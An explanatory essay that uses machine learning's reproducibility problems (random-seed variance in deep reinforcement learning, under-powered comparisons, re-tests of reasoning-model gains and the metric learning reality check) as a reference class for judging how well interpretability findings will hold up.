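# Machine Learning's Reproducibility Crises as a Guide to Interpretability's Prospects

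## What is being compared, and what must a reader know first?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, shifting it towards actions that lead to a higher numerical reward. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran one such algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' averages differed so much that they looked like results from two different algorithms.

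Between 2017 and 2021, researchers in several parts of machine learning found that much of their fields' published progress had come from lucky random seeds, comparisons with older methods that nobody had tuned properly, or choosing settings on the data meant for the final test. Interpretability, the study of how trained models work, shares researchers, conferences and habits with these fields, and people may come to rely on it for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that knowing how a model works inside will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour, but adds that it is unclear whether present methods can do this. If interpretability's findings contain the same errors, machine learning's record may be the best available guide to how many findings will hold up and which fixes will last.

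### Forecasting from past cases

That is an argument from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes help predict its outcome. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) first described the method in *Intuitive Prediction*. To predict the sales of a new novel, for example, a publisher can use both singular information, which is what they know about the author, style and plot, and distributional information, which is how similar novels have sold. People give distributional information too little weight even when they have it. Kahneman and Tversky traced the planning fallacy to this neglect. Scientists and writers with a long history of missed deadlines still underestimate how long their next project will take, because they think through its parts without considering how long such projects usually take.

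Their remedy has five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the average and spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive guess about the case at hand, judges how well such guesses predict, and then pulls the guess towards the class average. If $m$ is the class average, $g$ the guess, and $r$ a number running from 0 (guesses are worthless) to 1 (guesses are perfect), a simple way to write the corrected forecast is

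$$m + r(g - m).$$

A publisher whose impressions of manuscripts have never been related to sales should forecast the same figure for every book. Kahneman and Tversky had tried the procedure and found it workable, but offered it only as a suggestion because nobody had evaluated it systematically.

The forecast depends on the choice of class, and one case usually belongs to several. The novel is a book by its author, a book on its topic and a hard-cover novel, and those groups may have sold very differently. Kahneman and Tversky saw a trade-off between broad and narrow classes. A broad class gives good statistics, but about books that may have little in common with this one. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new one may fall outside the range they cover. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hans Reichenbach raised it in his work on probability.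 Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is somebody's degree of belief, have their own versions of the problem, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by adopting one of them. It is usually thought to trouble only frequentists, who define a probability as the share of cases in a class.

For cases that look unique, Kahneman and Tversky advised comparing a different quantity. The costs of developing two unrelated technologies are hard to compare, but we can easily compare the percentages by which the two projects overran their budgets. Similarly, nobody has precedents for what interpretability will discover, but we can ask what share of this young field's published findings will survive careful re-testing, which researchers have already studied in other fields.

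### How a machine learning paper supports its claim

A typical empirical paper in machine learning claims that a new method beats an older one. The usual way of testing such claims dates to the late 1980s. After hearing too many grand promises about artificial intelligence, DARPA, the US defence research agency, set researchers concrete problems with public data and scored their programs on data the programs had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts this history and lists four parts of a modern benchmark: a prediction problem, a standard dataset with a fixed split, a measure of error and a public ranking.

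Suppose a team has a new way of training image classifiers and 10,000 labelled photographs. The team splits the photographs at random into 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for the test. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives these proportions as an example of usual practice. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to fit the first 6,000 photographs. The team uses the validation photographs to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that a researcher picks and training does not learn. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The team trains many versions with different settings and keeps the one that does best on validation. It then uses the test set for the first time, and the model gets 91% right. An older method, the baseline, gets 90%, and the team publishes its result.

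The reported score is an average over the $n$ test examples. For a model $f$, with inputs $x_i$ and correct labels $y_i$, the measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where in this case $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that 91% accuracy is an error of 0.09. What the team wants to know is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over an endless supply of fresh photographs from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that make the measured error a fair estimate of the expected one. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them.

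A method whose true accuracy is 91% will score a little above or below that on any particular set of only 2,000 photographs. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.09 / 2000}$, or about 0.6 of a percentage point, so luck in the choice of test photographs could account for a good part of the one-point lead.

The team may also have used the test photographs to choose its settings. If it tried twenty settings, checked the test score of each and published the best, it chose partly for luck on those photographs. Choosing settings or stopping points by their score on the data meant for the final test is called test-set feedback. Statistics textbooks recommend keeping the test set out of reach until then, but *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts how machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet for everyone to reuse. According to Freiesleben and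 Zezulka, such reuse does not always spoil the estimate, though it can make the margin of error much wider.

A baseline, the method a new one is compared against, is weak if researchers chose or tuned it poorly. If a team tried two hundred settings for its own method but ran the baseline with its default settings, the comparison would partly measure tuning effort.

One random seed decides which photographs go into which part of the split, and another fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much such choices change a score. On five tasks, drawn from image recognition, language and the binding of protein fragments in the immune system, they varied one source of randomness in training 200 times while holding the others fixed. Redrawing the data changed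 the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and separate experiments found that the hyperparameter search produced about as much variance as the initial weights. Many researchers consider it enough to average over several sets of initial weights, but this leaves out the larger variation from the choice of data. The total variation was about as large as a single published improvement on the same tasks.

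### Reproduction, replication and progress

If a second group runs the team's code on the same photographs and gets 91% again, that is a reproduction. If the group instead writes its own program from the published description, or collects new photographs, and the new method still comes out ahead, that is a replication. Both can succeed when the baseline is untuned, even though the one-point gain will disappear once somebody tunes the older method. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) likewise points out that some results can be reproduced exactly but mean nothing because the original comparison was flawed. To find out whether a result shows progress, researchers need a separate test called a reality check, a study that re-runs published methods and tuned baselines under equal conditions.

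Researchers use these words inconsistently. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning and found eight different topics described as reproducibility. Reproduction in the sense just given was the main subject of 16.8% of the papers and replication of 15.8%, while the largest group, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of several models is better. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "results reproducibility" for a reimplementation that yields statistically similar values, which Raff and colleagues would call replicability, and "inferential reproducibility" for whether different experimental set-ups support the same wider conclusion. Henderson and colleagues presented the seed experiment as work on reproducibility, but Raff and colleagues classify it as replicability.

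From here on, *reproduction* means that an independent group obtains the published result using the original code and data. *Replication* means that an independent group obtains the finding with its own implementation or new data.

Claims of progress also differ in scope. A good score on ImageNet, the photograph collection at the centre of image recognition in the 2010s, supports a claim about photographs like those in ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a claim that the field has become better at image classification also requires showing that performance carries over to other image problems and that these problems capture what people mean by the task. There is evidence that the ranking of models carries over. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes an experiment in which researchers took the main model designs of the ImageNet years and trained them from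 scratch on ImageNot, a noisy collection from the web that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not transfer in this way, even between similar datasets, and the essay reports that rankings are less stable for language models tested on many tasks at once.

### Three methods of interpretability

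Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that influenced a model's output. In a common version for images, a program calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the model's score for "dog" and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that this was the dominant method in computer vision around 2020, though researchers were already growing sceptical of it.

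Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained model's behaviour by its internal components and what they compute. Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish this work from saliency. A typical product is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. When a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B", part of the explanation lies in its attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text. Some heads search for an earlier "A", and others pick out what came after it. Researchers support the claim that a circuit carries out a behaviour by showing that it nearly matches the full model's performance on that one narrow task.

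Single neurons make poor building blocks for such explanations because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. If $x$ is the activity at one point in the model, the SAE approximates it as $x \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are the learned features and nearly all the $a_i$ are zero for any one input. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate a feature and name it after what those inputs have in common. The idea comes from decades of work on sparse coding. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters.

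### Why machine learning is the nearest class

A forecast of interpretability's prospects could draw on several reference classes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on other sciences. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They obtained apparent signs of social emotion because the standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper also draws a parallel with psychology, where a replication crisis led researchers to register their hypotheses before collecting data and to run studies with more statistical power. Someone forecasting from psychology will expect interpretability to have a crisis followed by organised reform. Machine learning may suggest something else. The narrowest class would be interpretability's own past, such as the doubts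 about saliency maps, but it supplies few cases.

The main reason to compare interpretability with machine learning is that the two fields are close, though that doesn't settle whether the comparison holds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself a trained network. Its makers choose hyperparameters, start from a seed and report a score, just as the team with the photographs did, so they can fool themselves in the same ways.

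The institutions overlap too. ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, had a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, and natural language processing researchers have had their own interpretability workshop since 2018. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes the checklist from NeurIPS, another of the main conferences, with "yes" marked for whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. The checklist has the same question for papers on image classifiers, and NeurIPS doesn't require code to be released for either kind of paper. Much of the work on circuits came from OpenAI and then Anthropic, companies that also build the models.

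Interpretability and the rest of machine learning have also drawn similar complaints. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that relying on intuition risked "illusory progress" and had already caused it in some cases. Their examples were saliency methods and the study of single neurons. Around the same time, other machine learning researchers were finding much the same fault with their own benchmark tables.

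## Why did deep reinforcement learning results depend on random seeds?

Supervised training, such as that of the photograph classifier, uses a fixed dataset, so a model that starts badly still gets all 6,000 training photographs. In reinforcement learning, the program being trained, called the agent, collects its own data by acting. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, which a neural network computes in deep reinforcement learning. Whenever training changes the policy, it also changes which situations the agent meets next. An agent that happens to find a mediocre way of earning reward early on will gather most of its later experience from it and may never find a better one. Henderson and colleagues describe an example from a simulated swimming task, where an agent could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing without swimming.

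The seed also determines which random actions an agent tries, so two runs can diverge early and then train on different data. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two popular algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile of runs as a share of the range of possible scores. That gap was never more than 5% for image classifiers, but it was generally much larger for the reinforcement learning runs. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed outright. Only about a third of the score distributions passed a test for normality. The rest were lopsided or had two peaks, one for runs that worked and one for runs that didn't.

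### Ten identical runs

The experiment of splitting ten identical runs into two groups first appeared in a workshop paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with Henderson and colleagues' paper. Islam and colleagues had noticed that several public code libraries contained routines for finding the best random seed. They wanted to know whether a researcher could make a baseline look significantly worse by changing only the seed. They tested TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, on the HalfCheetah running task.

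The two groups of five differed with $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$, and Henderson and colleagues give the same figures. The $t$ value is the difference between the group averages divided by its standard error, and $p$ is the probability of a difference at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, the same procedure gave $p = 0.18$, which is not statistically significant. Both results average the test over the whole course of training, and each comes from one random split. They show that seeds alone can produce a convincing difference, but not how often this happens.

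Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs that differ only in their seeds. They began with two learning curves on HalfCheetah, five seeds each, that looked clearly different and passed a significance test with $p = 0.031$, even though both came from the same code for the same algorithm, DDPG. Then they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and counted how often a test found a significant difference. With groups of five, Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, gave false positives slightly more often than the intended 5%, while a bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, gave them about 10% of the time.

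Those rates would be tolerable in a field that ran such tests and published every comparison, but reinforcement learning did neither. Henderson and colleagues checked how many runs were behind the results in seven well-known papers, and found between three and nine in the papers that averaged all their runs. Two of the seven averaged only the best few, such as the top two or the top five. If a team runs a method ten times, with normally distributed scores, and reports the average of the best two, it inflates the result by about 1.3 standard deviations, which biases the comparison when the baseline is scored on all its runs.

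### Settings, code and choice of task

Seeds were one of several sources of variation. Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time and averaged five runs for each. When they enlarged PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, its average score on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. The same change raised DDPG's score on HalfCheetah from 4,198 to 5,579. Larger networks don't generally hurt PPO, but with this one each update changed the policy about 33 times as much, so a researcher who enlarges the network probably also has to reset the learning rate and other hyperparameters. A team that copies a baseline's settings from one paper and its network from another could make the baseline perform far worse without noticing.

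They also compared three public implementations of TRPO using the same hyperparameters. On HalfCheetah, the original code scored 1,939, a popular research library scored 834, and OpenAI's collection of baselines scored 205. A new method that scored 1,000 would beat TRPO or lose to it depending on which implementation it was compared with. The implementations differed in details that papers rarely mentioned, such as the optimiser for the part of the system that predicts future reward.

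Earlier papers using DDPG had multiplied all rewards by 0.1 to make training more stable. Islam and colleagues found much higher scores on HalfCheetah when they did not scale the rewards. Henderson and colleagues found that multipliers below 0.01 could stop the agent from learning, and that the best multiplier varied by task.

Which algorithm scored higher could also depend on the task. DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah against TRPO's 1,255, but on Hopper TRPO led 2,965 to 1,632. Some of these differences were large enough to detect with few runs. On the swimming task, TRPO beat DDPG 214 to 31, and five runs of each gave $p = 0.004$. Small sample sizes were mainly a problem for the modest improvements that most new papers reported.

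### How many runs does a comparison need?

Colas and colleagues approached this question with power analysis, a standard method for calculating how large an experiment must be to detect an effect of a given size. Suppose two methods have the same seed-to-seed standard deviation $\sigma$, and one is truly better by $\Delta$. The average of $n$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between two such averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ and standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

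A test declares a difference when the observed lead exceeds $z_1$ standard errors. For the usual 5% false-alarm rate, counting errors in both directions, $z_1 = 1.96$. The observed lead will itself scatter around $\Delta$. To clear the threshold in 80% of experiments, $\Delta$ has to lie a further $z_2 = 0.84$ standard errors above it, which gives $\Delta = (z_1 + z_2)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Solving for $n$,

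$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_1 + z_2)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Halving the true gain quadruples the number of seeds needed to detect it. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a true gain of 2 points, $n = 2 \times 25 \times 7.85 / 4 \approx 98$, so each method needs about 100 seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes only 16 seeds per method.

With five seeds per method, the standard error in this example is 3.2 points, and a real 2-point gain would pass the test less than one time in ten. To pass, the observed lead would have to exceed 6.2 points, more than three times the true gain. Five-seed comparisons will therefore miss most small improvements and exaggerate the ones they detect, even if every team is honest and every winning method really is slightly better.

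Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that add random exploration in different places. In a pilot with five seeds per version, one version led by 1,382 points, but $p = 0.1$. From the pilot's standard deviations, they calculated that a test with five seeds per version would have a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, and a test with ten would have a 19% chance. They then ran ten seeds per version and got $p = 0.0037$.

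The method's weak point is that the researcher has to estimate $\sigma$. An estimate from five pilot runs can easily be 40% too low, and in one of their simulated examples that error cut the recommended number of seeds from 17 to 7. They advise doing at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that averages across runs are roughly normally distributed. That is usually a safe assumption with 100 runs, but with five runs from one of Tanaka and Mahmood's two-humped distributions, the result depends heavily on how many of the five fail.

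### A hundred runs of Atari

A single task might be unusually erratic, so Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined a whole benchmark. In Atari 100k, an agent learns each of 26 video games from only two to three hours of play. Researchers rescale the scores so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human, average each game's scores over the runs, and report the median across games. Most papers had used three or five runs, and a few ten or twenty.

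Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game. To simulate many separate research teams, they repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and calculated the median score each time. The medians varied widely, and some published figures were far from the algorithm's average score. One algorithm, DER, appeared to be better than another, OTR, although OTR had the higher published figure. They concluded that a reliable median takes about 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs in each set, two medians for the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

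Changes in the scoring rules explained some of the other gains. Researchers had usually averaged an agent's scores at the end of training, but the papers on two newer methods, CURL and SUNRISE, used rules based on the highest score the agent reached, which noise inflates. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the older DER by CURL's rule, it scored far above CURL's published result, and when both methods were scored by the same rule, the evidence strongly favoured DER. Scoring by the maximum also accounted for much of SUNRISE's lead.

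Few groups have the computing power for 100 runs, so one proposed way to get more from a handful is to replace the median with the interquartile mean. Researchers pool the rescaled scores from all games and runs, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. For scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 9, the ordinary mean is 1.54, almost entirely because of the 9, while the interquartile mean is 0.5, the average of the middle four. On Atari 100k with ten runs per game, the interquartile mean averages 130 scores. The median depends on only the middle one or two games and would not change if an agent scored zero on nearly half of the games. The interquartile mean is steadier because it uses more of the data, so researchers can detect the same improvement with far fewer runs.

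The other tool is a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. The idea is to treat the runs at hand as a stand-in for all the runs one might have made:

1. For the first game, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same separately for every other game. This is the stratified part, and it keeps each game's share of the total fixed.
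3. Calculate the interquartile mean of the resampled scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times.
5. Cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

With three runs per game, there are very few distinct resamples for one game but a great many across 26 games. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm and found that the intervals were about right with ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three. They released the tools as a free software library, rliable.

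They then applied the same tools to published results on other benchmarks. On a set of robot control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, several claimed improvements had only a 50 to 70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game. On the full-length Atari benchmark, the intervals for C51 and the original deep learning agent, DQN, overlapped substantially once DQN had a newer optimiser, although researchers had considered C51 much better.

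The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the runs, which matters for safety because a method that fails completely one time in five can look as good as one that never fails. Tanaka and Mahmood make a related complaint that confidence intervals shrink as runs accumulate, while the risk that the next run will fail stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues' tools can be used to choose between algorithms on average merit, but someone who has to deploy a single trained agent needs to see the bad runs.

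### Can anyone afford a rigorous benchmark?

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, doubt that better statistics can fix the usual comparison. They ran eight standard algorithms on fourteen classic tasks, which were small enough to allow about 334,000 runs of each algorithm on each task, to approximate the true distribution of scores. They then sampled from these scores to simulate 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked what a researcher would have concluded.

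With 100 seeds for each pairing of algorithm and task, and every task weighted equally, Jordan and colleagues' 95% intervals were 0.15 wide on average, on a scale where overall performance mostly runs from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm took hundreds or thousands of seeds unless one was far ahead. Adding tasks made this easier, and adding similar algorithms made it harder. They also found that bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often in small samples, and advised against trusting them below 100 seeds. Colas and colleagues set the limit at 20, and Agarwal and colleagues at about ten. There is probably no single safe number, because the three studies used different tasks and summary scores, and Jordan and colleagues also required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once.

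Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on the full set of Atari games take more than 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor, so 100 runs would take over 20,000. Faster simulators help in some areas. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved a set of robot safety tasks onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. It used ten seeds per method because its confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. But intervals always narrow more slowly as runs accumulate, and whether ten seeds are enough depends on how far apart the methods are. Agarwal and colleagues also expected researchers to use extra computing power for harder tasks instead of more runs.

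Jordan and colleagues would rather researchers ask why an algorithm scored well, which a benchmark can't establish. They recommend controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. In their survey of 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% contained benchmark comparisons and 35% contained scientific testing.

Jordan and colleagues' own example concerns exploration, the problem of getting an agent to try unfamiliar actions. One family of methods gives the agent a bonus for visiting states it has rarely visited, and another restarts it from such states. They asked whether these methods improve the agent's behaviour everywhere or only along its usual routes. They built a grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 placed ten steps away and a reward of 10 placed seventeen steps away. The grid was small enough that they could calculate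 the best achievable result from every square and measure how far each agent fell short. Restarting improved behaviour across more of the grid than the bonuses did. None of the methods came close to the optimum. They had not expected this, and suspected it was partly because the step size stayed fixed during training.

A four-room grid is much simpler than a robot, and they accept that benchmarks are still useful for checking that an idea works at scale. Their alternative also has to account for random seeds, so they ran every condition 100 times. Interpretability is largely scientific testing in this sense, so its researchers may not have to rank many similar algorithms, but they still have to find out whether an explanation holds for more than one run.

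### The same problem in language models

From late 2024, reinforcement learning became a standard way to train language models to reason. The model writes out solutions to problems with checkable answers, usually in mathematics, and earns a reward when the final answer is right. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Many teams applied variants of this method to small open models and reported improvements, often on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition questions on which one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

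Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested these models under uniform conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Language models pick each word partly at random, so a trained model's answers differ each time a test is run. Across 20 seeds, the same model's scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the hardware could shift a model's score by up to 8 points. They then tested every model with the same software and suitable settings, running the small tests ten times.

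Many of the models started from R1-Distill, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between attempts. Three models from the OpenRS project, which had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%.

Most of the gains in this group fell within the range of scores that R1-Distill produced across repeated attempts. This is a good reason to distrust a result from a single attempt, but a gain averaged over ten attempts could still be real, because the average varies much less than a single score. FastCuRL, another model in the group, averaged 36.3% on AIME'24, 7.6 points above R1-Distill. If attempts are the only source of noise, that lead has a standard error of about 2 points, so variation between attempts is a poor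 explanation for it. The lead shrank to 4.7 points on the following year's test, AIME'25, and Hochlehnert and colleagues took this as a sign that the method had been fitted to the older test.

They found exceptions. DeepScaleR, which also started from R1-Distill, scored 37.0% on AIME'24 and kept a lead of 8 points on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning helped base models much more, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. One such method, Oat-Zero, raised a 7-billion-parameter base model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, but the maker's instruction-trained version of that model scored 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero was the only reinforcement-learning model to beat such a version by wide margins, on five of the six tests. Supervised training on reasoning written by larger models also brought large gains that carried over to AIME'25. All the reinforcement-learning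 models in these comparisons had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the largest systems.

These seeds changed only the answers of finished models. A claim about a training method also has to hold when the model is retrained, and several papers from 2026 tested this. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a team retrained a model with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. The variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar that papers usually report. The team had been comparing training recipes as though that variation were zero.

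Some training runs still fail altogether. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) tested plain GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model and four seeds. Two runs reached 43 to 47% accuracy and the other two collapsed to 7.7%, so the average of 26.4% was not close to any run's result.

Other results vary much less between seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a new variant, VEPO, on three seeds and averaged the scores over six mathematics tests. VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters, and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 at 7 billion. The standard deviation between seeds was about half a point, a tenth of the value in the worked example above, which cuts the number of runs required by a factor of 100. Three seeds are therefore enough to make VEPO's 2-point gain credible. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which studies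 training models to write code, reports standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion parameters and 0.5 or less at 32 billion. Larger models and broader tests may therefore reduce the problem, though neither paper ran more than three seeds per method, and three runs can easily miss an occasional collapse.

The number of methods compared also matters. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared variants of DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, on school mathematics problems with five seeds per variant. The best variant beat plain DPO by 4.1 points with $p = 0.013$. Correcting for the roughly twenty variants in the study lowered the significance threshold to 0.0026, so even this gain was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to confirm or rule out a gain of this size.

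*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) had enough runs to establish a small difference. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 24 seeds, adding a filter to GRPO improved accuracy by 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.6. That is a sound result by the standards of Henderson and Agarwal. But when the experimenters doubled GRPO's learning rate without adding the filter, accuracy rose by the same 1.9 points. The filter's gain over the original baseline was real, but running 24 seeds could not reveal that the baseline could have used twice the learning rate.

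## Had metric learning improved as much as its papers claimed?

Metric learning researchers also compared new methods with neglected baselines, and kept doing so for years.

Metric learning trains a network to turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items have embeddings that are close together. A shop can embed its product photographs and a customer's snapshot of a shoe, then show the products whose embeddings are closest to the snapshot's. Face verification accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. These networks have to work on shoes and faces they weren't trained on, so researchers test them on classes absent from the training data.

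### Two losses from 2006

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, and most metric learning papers proposed a new one. The contrastive loss compares pairs. If $d_p$ is the distance between two items of the same class and $d_n$ the distance between two items of different classes,

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = [d_p - m_{\text{pos}}]_+ + [m_{\text{neg}} - d_n]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Training pulls same-class pairs to within $m_{\text{pos}}$ of each other and pushes other pairs at least $m_{\text{neg}}$ apart. The triplet loss takes an anchor, a positive item of the same class and a negative item of another class:

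$$L_{\text{triplet}} = [d_{ap} - d_{an} + m]_+.$$

It only requires the negative to be further from the anchor than the positive is, by a margin $m$.

Suppose two photographs of robins are 0.30 apart and a photograph of a wren is 0.45 from the first robin. With $m_{\text{pos}} = 0$ and $m_{\text{neg}} = 0.5$, the contrastive loss is $0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35$, so training moves the robins together and the wren away. With a margin of 0.1, the triplet loss is $[0.30 - 0.45 + 0.1]_+ = 0$, so training moves none of them. With a margin of 1, the triplet loss is 0.85, so training still moves the robins together and the wren away, even though the wren is already further from the first robin than the second robin is.

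### What the papers had compared

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers had reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss, often based on unequal comparisons.

Researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, and some of these networks are better starting points than others. Before any metric learning, GoogleNet found a bird of the right species for 41.1% of the images in CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, while the newer BN-Inception did so for 51.1%. The online supplement to *A Metric Learning Reality Check* lists seven papers from 2017 to 2019 whose authors used a stronger network than most of their competitors without disclosing the difference. Others used longer embeddings, which also raise accuracy. One team compared its own embeddings of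 512 or 1,536 numbers with rival results that mostly used 64.

Some changes that improved results appeared only in the code. Four teams described a simple way of cropping the training images in their papers but used a more elaborate one that reduces overfitting. One of these teams also didn't report that it froze part of the network during training, which added 2 points on CUB200 according to a comment in its code.

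Researchers typically split the classes evenly between a training set and a test set, with no validation set. They routinely checked test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value, which meant they used the test set to choose the model. None of the papers listed in the supplement used a validation set or gave confidence intervals.

The usual measures also hid differences between methods. Recall@1, or top-1 precision, is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, so it ignores every other neighbour. Normalised mutual information measures how well clusters of embeddings match the true classes, but it rises with the number of classes. A GoogleNet with random weights scored 81.2 out of 100 on this measure for Stanford Online Products, which has over 22,000 classes.

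Musgrave and colleagues preferred a measure called MAP@R. For an image with $R$ others of its class in the test set,

$$\text{MAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i),$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of correct results among the nearest $i$ if the $i$-th is correct, and 0 otherwise. With $R = 10$, a search that gets only the first result right scores 10%, one that gets the first and second right scores 20%, and one that gets all ten right scores 100%. Recall@1 gives all three 100%.

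### Fourteen methods under equal conditions

They then tested fourteen methods, made up of thirteen losses and a second version of one of them that added a procedure for selecting informative pairs. All used BN-Inception, embeddings of 128 numbers and batches of 32 images, the number the network processes between adjustments. The datasets were CUB200, Cars196 (196 car models) and Stanford Online Products.

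For each method and dataset, a search program tried 50 combinations of the loss's settings:

1. It divided the training classes into four parts.
2. It trained on three parts and measured accuracy on the fourth, rotating until each part had served once for validation.
3. It used the average validation accuracy to choose the next combination.

This came to 8,400 trained models. Musgrave and colleagues took the best settings, repeated the training ten times and only then used the test classes. They scored the four models from each repeat separately, and also joined their embeddings into one of 512 numbers. The joined embeddings gave these top-1 precisions, in per cent:

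| Method | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

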